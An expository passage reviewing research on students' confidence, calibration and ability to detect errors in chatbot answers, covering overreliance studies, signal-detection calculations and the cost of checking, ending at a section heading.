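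An underconfident student can make the opposite mistake, even if he knows exactly how accurate his chatbot is. Say he gets 70% of a certain kind of question right but feels only 50% sure of his answers, perhaps after a bad exam, and the chatbot gets 55% right. He follows it and scores 55%, 15 points lower than he would have scored alone.

Miscalibrated confidence does no harm if the student still judges correctly whether she or the chatbot is more likely to be right. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and she is right 55% of the time, she should follow it whether she feels 60% or 90% sure of her own answer. As chatbots improve, underconfidence lowers marks less and overconfidence lowers them more.

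### Knowing which answers to hand over

So far, each student has been equally confident in every answer on the test. Real students are surer of some answers than others, so metacognitive sensitivity matters.

Imagine three students, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who know the same physics and differ only in how sure they feel of their answers. On a 20-question test, each gets 9 of the 10 questions on motion right but only 3 of the 10 on electricity, or 60% overall. Their chatbot is right 75% of the time on each topic.

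| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on motion (9 of 10 right) | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence on electricity (3 of 10 right) | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Answers handed over to the chatbot | All 20 | The 10 on electricity | None |
| Expected score | 75% | 82.5% | 60% |

Ana is well calibrated over the whole test but has no metacognitive sensitivity, so she can only hand all of the questions to the chatbot or none. Ben keeps his 9 right answers on motion and gains an average of 7.5 on electricity, so he scores higher than either he or the chatbot would alone. Chloe is as good as Ben at sensing which of her answers are weaker, but she is overconfident about all of them.

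Chloe's problem is easier to fix. If her teacher tells her to keep an answer only when she feels at least 90% sure, she will make the same choices as Ben. No cut-off helps Ana, because she feels equally sure of all her answers. A student needs good calibration to put the cut-off in the right place, and good sensitivity for it to separate her correct answers from her wrong ones.

Ben's advantage also depends on the chatbot getting different questions wrong than he does. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time on motion and 55% on electricity would still average 75%, but Ben's split would score 72.5%, so he would do better to let it answer every question. Students therefore need some idea of where a chatbot is weak as well as how good it is on average.

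### Early experiments on overconfidence

Most of the evidence on self-confidence and AI advice comes from adults paid to take part in online studies. The best-known experiments up to 2024 also used an AI that gave one prediction or choice at a time, with no conversation. These studies are useful background, but they provide only indirect evidence about how students use chatbots.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied how confidence develops over a series of decisions and affects whether people take an AI's advice. According to the accompanying dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), 100 participants chose the best next move in 30 chess puzzles with an AI's help, after three practice puzzles. Later papers draw two findings from this work. Self-confidence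 may influence reliance on the AI more than confidence in the AI does. Participants also lost confidence in themselves when the AI got worse, because they saw the shared decisions go wrong more often. A student whose chatbot gives bad answers might similarly come to doubt her own ability.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied people who overestimate themselves. They recruited 249 adults (average age 38) through Prolific and gave them two batches of six logic questions, each with four options. For each question, participants answered, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four questions in each batch and wrong on two. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right.

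In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged their score correctly and 50% for people who underestimated it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 27% of the time, compared with 58% and 65% for the other two groups, respectively. Their final accuracy was 45%, but they would have scored 67% by copying the AI.

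This looks like the overconfident student in the practice test. However, some of the difference comes from how He and colleagues formed the groups. They compared each person's estimate with their *final* score, after the advice. Suppose two people both expect to get four right, and one of them rejects two pieces of good advice. That person scores lower and so is more likely to count as an overestimator. Rejecting advice can therefore be a reason people are classed as overconfident, as well as a result of overconfidence. How often students reject correct advice in real coursework is a separate question.

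The experiment also included a tutorial, which half the participants received between the two batches. It consisted of four questions on which the AI was right twice and wrong twice. Participants saw the correct answer to each and, if they had got it wrong, a handwritten explanation of why. The other half answered the same four questions without any feedback. These are the results for people who had the tutorial and had misjudged their score in the first batch:

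| | Overestimators, before and after | Underestimators, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

Both groups judged their scores more accurately after the tutorial, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the underestimators did much worse on the questions. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made them overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to take its advice. The overestimators' improvements did not pass the study's strict test of significance.

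Luck could explain much of this table, because six questions are very few. Someone who scores higher than she expected on six questions has often been lucky, and her next score will tend to be lower with or without a tutorial. Likewise, someone who scores lower than she expected will tend to score higher next time. A fairer test is to compare everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not. On the second batch, He and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups in accuracy or in any measure of reliance. The study is weak evidence both that such a tutorial helps overconfident people and that it harms underconfident ones.

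### Can people learn to be better calibrated?

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve calibration directly in a series of three studies, again with adults from Prolific. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each participant's answers into groups by stated confidence, and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

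calibration error = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. A perfect score is zero, which Ana would get because all her answers fall into one group with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. Someone can therefore have a low calibration error without knowing which answers to hand over.

Ma and colleagues dealt with this by also looking at single answers. They counted a person's confidence as matching if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. In the first study, with 94 people, final answers were wrong more often when confidence did not match correctness. People with a larger calibration error also showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). But the researchers counted any wrong final answer given alongside wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had been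 wrong from the start. People who were bad at guessing incomes would therefore score badly on both measures.

The second study compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people, without any AI:

- *Thinking the opposite*: before stating their confidence, participants named facts that pointed to the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong.
- *Betting*: participants could bet up to ten coins on each answer, and the coins were worth real money at the end.
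- *Feedback*: participants made 20 extra guesses and saw after each whether they had been right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

Thinking the opposite and feedback both reduced calibration error compared with no training, but betting did not. People found thinking the opposite more mentally demanding. Those with no training were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two successful groups rated theirs. If a teacher asks students whether they are good at judging their own answers, those who need help may give the most reassuring replies.

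In the third study, 57 people went through the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then made 20 guesses with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. People who had received feedback were better calibrated and more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They rejected correct advice less often and had better final scores. However, they were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, or significantly more accurate on the cases where they and the AI had first disagreed.

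The better final scores may have little to do with how people used the AI. The feedback group had practised on 20 extra cases with the answers, and 78% of their first guesses were right, slightly better than the AI. Seeing its advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. They may mainly have learned to guess incomes. A similar gain in a physics class would be a good result, but it would be evidence that students had learned physics rather than how to use AI better.

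The study also found that when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, people given feedback made more errors than people without it, because they gave more weight to the AI's confidence. Students who have learned to compare their confidence with a chatbot's therefore need a chatbot that is more likely to be right when it expresses more confidence.

### When the AI's confidence rubs off

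Studies since 2025 have raised a different problem for the defer-or-keep rule. It needs separate estimates for the student and the chatbot, and these may not stay separate.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this with 270 adults in the United States, aged 37 on average. Participants made the same kind of income guesses in three blocks of 40. They worked alone in the first and last blocks. In the middle block, they gave their own answer and confidence for each case before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

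During the middle block, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the confidence the AI expressed, an effect called confidence transfer. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations, and in the last block, without the AI, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. People stated their confidence on each case before seeing the AI's, so they weren't just copying the number on the screen.

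Participants' accuracy did not change. Working alone, they were right about 64% of the time, so anyone whose confidence rose toward 80% would have become more confident without reason. The AI was well calibrated, but its confidence was appropriate only for its own answers, not for theirs.

Half the participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less toward the AI's, and by the last block their gap no longer differed significantly from its starting value. This is encouraging for homework with an answer key. However, everyone worked with the AI in the middle block. Without a group that did all three blocks alone, some of the change could have come from participants getting used to the task. Participants also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, while chatbots usually convey it through wording, so the size of the effect with students and chatbots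 is unknown.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a task closer to ordinary chatbot use in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked 200 adults, broadly representative of the US population in age and sex, to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could request a plan that GPT-4 had written beforehand, and did so 81% of the time. They requested it less when they were confident in their own planning and more when they were confident in the AI. Both kinds of confidence were about equally strongly linked to asking, so the chess study's idea that self-confidence matters more may not apply to this kind of task.

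More than half of the plans that people wrote after requesting advice were at least 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 5% of the plans written without advice. The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan. People included that step in 15% of the plans they wrote with advice and 30% of those they wrote without it. The plans written with advice were otherwise more complete, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those written without it.

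People who asked for advice may differ from people who didn't, so a second study with 300 adults assigned the advice at random. Again, those who received it produced fuller plans but restored fewer of the missing steps (18% against 25%). Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. With advice, however, it followed people's confidence beforehand less closely. This would mean that, compared with people working alone, those who started out unsure became more confident and those who started out sure became less so. Neither change carried over to the next event they planned alone.

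Self-confidence can also make people more careful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a 2025 survey of 319 people who use AI in office and professional work. Those with more trust in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported doing more to evaluate and steer its output. These are self-reports from workers, but they suggest why simply lowering students' confidence would be a mistake. A student who thinks she is bad at physics has little reason to check the chatbot's reading of a graph against her own. Koch argues that the danger is confidence based on how good the output looks, and also describes people who overestimated their scores on AI-assisted reasoning tests.

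### Saying "I don't know"

The defer-or-keep rule assumes that the student has to submit one of the two answers. Sometimes neither is good enough, and the sensible response is to say "I don't know" and look for better evidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments on whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer.

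The participants were 3,132 adults from Prolific, not a sample of students. Each faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the hairstyle of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. They could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose details that the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

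In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of asking the AI about each one. Those working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with the AI. Because the AI sometimes failed to respond, the researchers repeated the experiment in Study 1b with 310 new people and AI replies saved from Study 1a. People declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% with it.

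The other three experiments added financial stakes for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 reminded people of these stakes at every question, and Study 4 also showed the AI's answer without participants having to request it.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
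|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people), no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people), no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total. The advice therefore led to wrong answers on questions they would have left blank, and also replaced answers that some people would have got right by themselves.

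Stakes helped a little. People asked the AI slightly less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3, for example) and were right more often when they had access to it. But they still declined far less than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant sign of this weakening in any of the three experiments.

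Over six questions with stakes in Study 2, a typical person would have lost about 7 cents without the AI and about 38 cents with it, according to a rough calculation from the study's averages. Both would have done better by declining every question, which would have lost them nothing.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer about the films from 0 to 100. Without the AI or stakes, average confidence was 29.6 and people got 28% right, so as a group they were well calibrated. With the AI but no stakes, average confidence was 75.9 and people got only 10% right, so the AI's answers left them far too confident. With stakes, average confidence was 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it.

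Most people with the AI seem to have written down what it said. Two of the 18 saved replies contain an answer the researchers accept as right (a green turtle and a white football shirt). Someone who copied every reply would therefore score about 11%, close to what people with the AI scored when there were no stakes.

The drop in "I don't know" could have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know the AI was nearly always wrong, and nobody corrected them during the task. A person who has no idea what colour the turtle is, and thinks the AI probably knows, is applying the defer-or-keep rule correctly to a mistaken estimate of the AI's accuracy. It is harder to defend confidence of 76 out of 100 in an unchecked answer about a minor detail, or giving up an answer one already had.

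Because the AI in the experiments was almost always wrong, the results are also a poor guide to how often students would go wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If a chatbot is usually right, many students who stop saying "I don't know" will hand in correct answers. The experiments did not test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is reliable, or whether they can tell which of its answers they should question.

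A classroom test could study this by letting students answer "I don't know" both before and after they see the chatbot's answer. Neither RAIR nor RSR would count a student who starts with "I don't know" and then accepts a wrong answer, so the researcher should report these cases separately. The test should also leave out the confidence rating on some questions. People without the AI declined to answer much less often in Study 2 than in the other experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that being asked how sure they were had encouraged them to guess.

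## Reading the answer: what lets a student notice an error

The physics student could check 51 metres against her graph. A student who has nothing to check against, or doesn't think to check, has to judge an answer by how it reads. She may notice that it is clear, detailed and confident, or that it gives reasons or lists sources. Psychologists call such signs cues. A cue is useful only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, and few experiments have found that people can use the cues in chatbot text to tell the two apart.

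### Fluency and length

A classmate who doesn't understand collisions will often explain them haltingly, so fluency is some guide to what a classmate knows. But a chatbot writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. The reader's sense of following the text is no more reliable. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) uses "illusion of understanding" to mean a reader's mistaken belief that she has understood an explanation, and argues that this belief is closely tied to how good the explanation seems.

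*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) sorts the errors in AI feedback on statistics exams by their likely effect. Some should be easy to spot, such as an objection to an answer written as €0.30 instead of 30 cents. Others are convincingly worded explanations that get a concept wrong and could mislead students without their noticing. The researchers sorted the errors by what they expected students to notice.

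In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge answers from the text alone. They showed 301 adults in the United States, with a median age of 34, 40 questions each with a model's answer, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice items from high-school to professional level. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

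A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which users normally do not see. Steyvers and colleagues compared this hidden confidence with people's estimates. One of their measures, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. These are the results for the models' ordinary explanations:

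| | AUC of the model's hidden confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. That finding is harder to interpret because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a better success rate would have looked overconfident in them. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how people rank the answers.

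A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

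### Stated certainty

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded by beginning its explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with this wording for all three models, so they do pay attention to a chatbot's expressions of doubt.

A chatbot's tone may have little to do with its accuracy. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, note that most public chatbots sound confident by default, even when they are making things up. Wording was also unrelated to accuracy in their experiment, because the researchers asked for all three versions of each answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. Told to be brief and sound sure, it explained that velocity is "conserved in collisions",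 which is wrong because the conserved quantity is momentum. A student who noticed this mistake might reject the correct answer.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all these questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer does not help much if a person has no better answer and cannot decline to answer or look it up.

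Stating uncertainty can help in some settings. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 404 people, some of whom saw a language model express uncertainty in its answers to medical questions. They found that this reduced over-reliance and made people's own answers more accurate, particularly when the model wrote in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...").

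### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the averages. *d*′ measures discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a greater tendency to agree.

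| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

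Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. By the accuracy formula, however, a reply with sources alone is better than one with both sources and an explanation only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time.

The links were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly only 37% of the time when they opened a source, and 24% of the time when they had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

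Links can also reassure people who never open them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence in the final answer was 4.9 out of 7 without links and 5.4 with them. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer more believable, and cite earlier work finding that AI search engines often made statements their sources did not support. A list of links is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, much weaker than the content of the linked pages.

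A contradiction inside the explanation is another useful cue. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put the share at just under half. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, even though the evidence against them was in the same paragraph, compared with 83.3% for the other wrong explanations. With only three such questions, the lower rate may simply mean that those questions were easier to doubt.

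### Middle-school students and ChatGPT

The experiments so far used adults. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) studied 63 French middle-school students aged 14 and 15, who used ChatGPT 3.5 on science problems in class. Each student worked on six problems, each with a text, a picture and a suggested prompt for ChatGPT. Some prompts were precise and gave the necessary context, while others were vague.

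Students first rated how confident they were in their knowledge of the topic and judged whether the suggested prompt was good. They could then use that prompt or write their own, and ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked. They rated each reply's usefulness from 1 to 3, then explained the science in up to three sentences of their own.

Students were poor at telling good prompts from bad ones. Their average *d*′ was 0.19, not significantly different from zero. They also used 75.9% of the prompts they had just called poor. Writing their own instead would not have helped much, so this may not have been a failure of control. The good suggested prompts led to what the researchers considered a clear, in-depth reply 84.4% of the time. Students' own prompts did so only 38.9% of the time, little better than the 31.1% for the vague suggested prompts.

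The students did no better at judging ChatGPT's replies. They gave a 2 or a 3 to 75.9% of the replies that the researchers considered good and to 71.4% of those they considered poor. The average *d*′ was 0.07, again no different from chance. Only 14 of the 63 students asked follow-up questions, 22 in total.

Students may have judged the replies better than their scores suggest, because Abdelghani and colleagues counted a rating of 2 for a vague reply as a failure to recognise it. A 2 meant that the reply was "general/incomplete" and did not fully help, which is a fair description of a vague reply. A student who gave every good reply a 3 and every vague one a 2 would have scored as if she could not tell them apart. The researchers also graded replies for depth and clarity, so a poor reply was not necessarily false. The study is evidence that students settled for shallow explanations, but it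 did not test whether they would have caught the 51 metres error.

Students' final explanations were correct on 51% of the problems. Students who received more good replies did better, as did those who asked follow-up questions after poor ones. Students who were better at telling good replies from poor ones also tended to give better explanations, but this link was weaker.

Abdelghani and colleagues also surveyed the students on their attitudes to AI and their metacognition. Students with more positive attitudes were worse at judging both prompts and replies (standardised coefficients of −0.39 and −0.30). Those who reported more planning and monitoring of their learning were somewhat better at judging prompts, with a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the differences between students. The researchers don't report such a link for judging replies, and they found none for asking follow-up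 questions. A later workshop study using the same tasks, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), found that self-reported metacognition did not reliably predict what 116 students did.

Students who were more confident in their knowledge of a topic were worse at judging replies about it (−0.35). Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that knowledge did not protect students from misjudging replies, but they measured only how much students thought they knew. A student who wrongly believes she understands photosynthesis would report high confidence and might well accept a vague reply because it seems to agree with her. A short quiz before the task would have separated the students who knew the science from those who only thought they did.

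### Watching novice programmers read

In an earlier study, *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in an introductory programming course at a small US university. The students had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The tools have changed a great deal since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but still few studies observe students this closely.

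Twenty of the 21 students finished, but the researchers noted what they called metacognitive difficulties in ten. One of the ten followed Copilot's suggestions toward adding up the numbers, which the task did not call for. Another skipped ChatGPT's explanation of an error and looked straight at its code. A third spent two minutes reading ChatGPT's code, then put pieces of it in the wrong places, so reading for longer did not guarantee better judgment. One student without these difficulties glanced at Copilot's suggestions and dismissed a bad one with "No I don't want that." That student had a plan for the program and could compare each suggestion with it.

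Prather and colleagues report that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the others. These averages differ slightly from those calculated from the paper's figures for individual students, which are 32.5% for the ten with difficulties and 25.1% for the other eleven. The published averages can be reproduced only by counting the one student who failed to finish, and who had five of the difficulties, among the students without difficulties. The paper reports no significance test of the gap, and a rough calculation from the corrected figures suggests that chance could easily explain it.

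The share of suggestions a student accepts is a poor measure of judgment. One student accepted 33% of the suggestions and finished in five minutes, because the ones they accepted were exactly what the program needed.

### Missing knowledge or poor monitoring?

Students may miss errors mainly because they don't know the subject, rather than because of their metacognition. The programming study can't rule this out, because students with lower course grades had more difficulties, and some of these directly involved knowledge, such as having the wrong idea of how to solve the problem or being behind in the course without realising it.

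Several studies support the explanation that knowing the subject helps students notice errors. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary-school pupils heard right and wrong answers from a robot running on ChatGPT. Most could tell them apart, and pupils who got the maths right themselves were better at spotting the robot's errors. Mahmoud (2026) likewise argues in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* that fluent output can be most persuasive to learners who know least.

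The most direct evidence on physics comes from Deutsch and Oca's *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026). They showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to conceptual questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. One solution in each pair was wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects.

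These students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Their *d*′ was about 2.2, far higher than in most of the other experiments. Parts of the paper describe the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, which contradicts its own figures. The adults in Steyvers and colleagues' study, most of whom lacked specialised knowledge, had an AUC equivalent to a *d*′ of only about 0.3. Subject knowledge is an obvious reason for the difference, though the questions, models and ways of recording judgments also differed.

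Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more frequently made fewer correct judgments, with a correlation of −0.36. They interpret this as weaker detection of AI errors, but the students made only 22 wrong judgments, 16 of which were rejections of right solutions. The correlation could therefore mean that frequent users were more likely to reject right solutions, and it is weak evidence that they were more likely to accept wrong ones.

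Asking students "Is this solution correct?" also prompts them to check for errors, which is part of the monitoring they would otherwise have to do themselves. In another study, participants had to think of that question on their own. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) describes an experiment in which Tiffany Li, a researcher at Stevens Institute of Technology, and her colleagues had 177 college students and adult learners study introductory statistics with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. Participants could use an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems with the replies.

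In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the low scores suggest that many did not notice. The paper describes the setting as quasi-experimental, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

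Both explanations fit this result. The participants were learning the subject, and errors lowered scores more for those with less prior knowledge. But the available textbook contained the information they lacked, and most did not look it up at the right moment. Li told Stevens News that some participants saw no need to check a reply unless it conflicted with what they already knew. Students who do this will check least on the topics they know least about. Monitoring and knowledge are hard to separate here, because students usually sense an error when it conflicts with something they know.

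Theta's self-contradicting answers are easier to interpret. The reply gave two conflicting figures for Brazil's population, so lack of subject knowledge cannot easily explain why most people still agreed with it. They may have failed to monitor whether the reply made sense, or they may not have made the effort to read it closely.

None of these studies used performance tests to measure both knowledge and metacognition. Abdelghani and colleagues came closest, but they relied on students' own reports for both. In a better study, students would first take a physics test without AI and rate their confidence in each answer, which would measure both their knowledge and their metacognitive sensitivity. A week later, they would judge chatbot answers, some of them wrong, to closely matched questions.

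Suppose a student solved five questions on the first test, and the chatbot now gets the matching five wrong. If she accepts three of the wrong answers, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of those mistakes. If she catches all five but accepts wrong answers on topics she had failed, a lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation. The researcher could then ask whether metacognitive sensitivity predicts who catches errors among students with the same physics score. The first test should be neither very easy nor very hard, because sensitivity is difficult to measure in a student who gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

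Correlations alone could reflect other causes, such as interest in the subject, so the study should randomly assign students to one of four groups. One group would get a physics lesson on the topics in the test, another would practise judging their confidence, a third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. The confidence practice should use another subject, such as history, because practice with physics questions would also teach physics. If missing knowledge is the main problem, the physics lesson should raise *d*′ and the confidence practice should have little effect. If poor monitoring is the main problem, the confidence practice should help even on questions that students could already solve.

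### When errors are rare or subtle

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. A student's chatbot may be wrong far less often, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Airport screeners looking for weapons and doctors looking for tumours face the same difficulty.

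Signal-detection theory offers one reason. As errors become rarer, a slightly odd impression is more likely to come from a right answer, so a sensible student needs a stronger impression before she rejects anything. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is:

*c* = −(1 ÷ *d*′) × ln[*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)]

Here *a* is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how many wrong answers a student would accept at this threshold. Her *d*′ is 1.20 for ordinary errors, as in class two, and 0.60 for subtler ones.

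| Chatbot is right | Ordinary errors accepted (*d*′ = 1.20) | Subtle errors accepted (*d*′ = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 27% | 38% |
| 80% of the time | 71% | 98% |
| 95% of the time | 97% | Nearly 100% |

With the best of these chatbots, she accepts almost every wrong answer. This is reasonable, because her sense of what is wrong is too weak to justify rejecting answers that are nearly always right. She still accepts fewer wrong answers overall, about 5 in every 100 questions with the chatbot that is right 95% of the time, compared with about 14 with the one that is right half the time.

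The calculation assumes that she must accept or reject each answer on her first impression. If she can check an answer in ten seconds, as with the graph, a much weaker doubt is enough reason to check. The calculation also assumes that she keeps looking for errors after a long run of right answers.

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether students miss a larger share of a chatbot's errors when errors are rarer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Theta was much less accurate than real chatbots, and they call for studies that vary accuracy. Such a test would not need hundreds of questions per student. Two groups of 100 students could each judge 20 answers, with only the last answer wrong for one group and ten wrong for the other, including the same last one. Each group would then have 100 chances to catch that error.

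## Effort, time pressure, trust and stakes

A student can have everything she needs to find an error and still not look for it. The physics student had the graph, knew how to read it and could have checked the answer in ten seconds. But suppose it was late, she had four more problems to do and the chatbot had been right about the last nine. Whether she checks depends partly on her situation, such as how much time she has and how much a wrong answer would matter, and partly on more lasting traits, such as how much she trusts AI and whether she enjoys working things out.

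### When a check is worth the effort

Most checks of a good chatbot's answers find no errors. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time and checking reveals 90% of its errors. A student who checks every answer will find an error in 4.5% of them. If each check takes ten seconds, that is just under four minutes per error found. If checking means redoing a ten-minute problem, it is about 3.7 hours. Few students would spend that long to save one homework mark, and that seems reasonable.

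Checking takes less time per error found when the student has reason to doubt the answer. If the bend in the graph looks odd and she thinks there is an even chance of an error, the ten-minute check works out to about 22 minutes per error found. The calculation also leaves out what she would learn by redoing the problem, which is usually why the teacher set it.

Students rarely know how accurate their chatbot is on a given kind of problem, so they cannot properly judge whether an answer is worth checking. They go by habit, trust and how much they feel like working. The question is how often they skip checks that would have been easy and useful.

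### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

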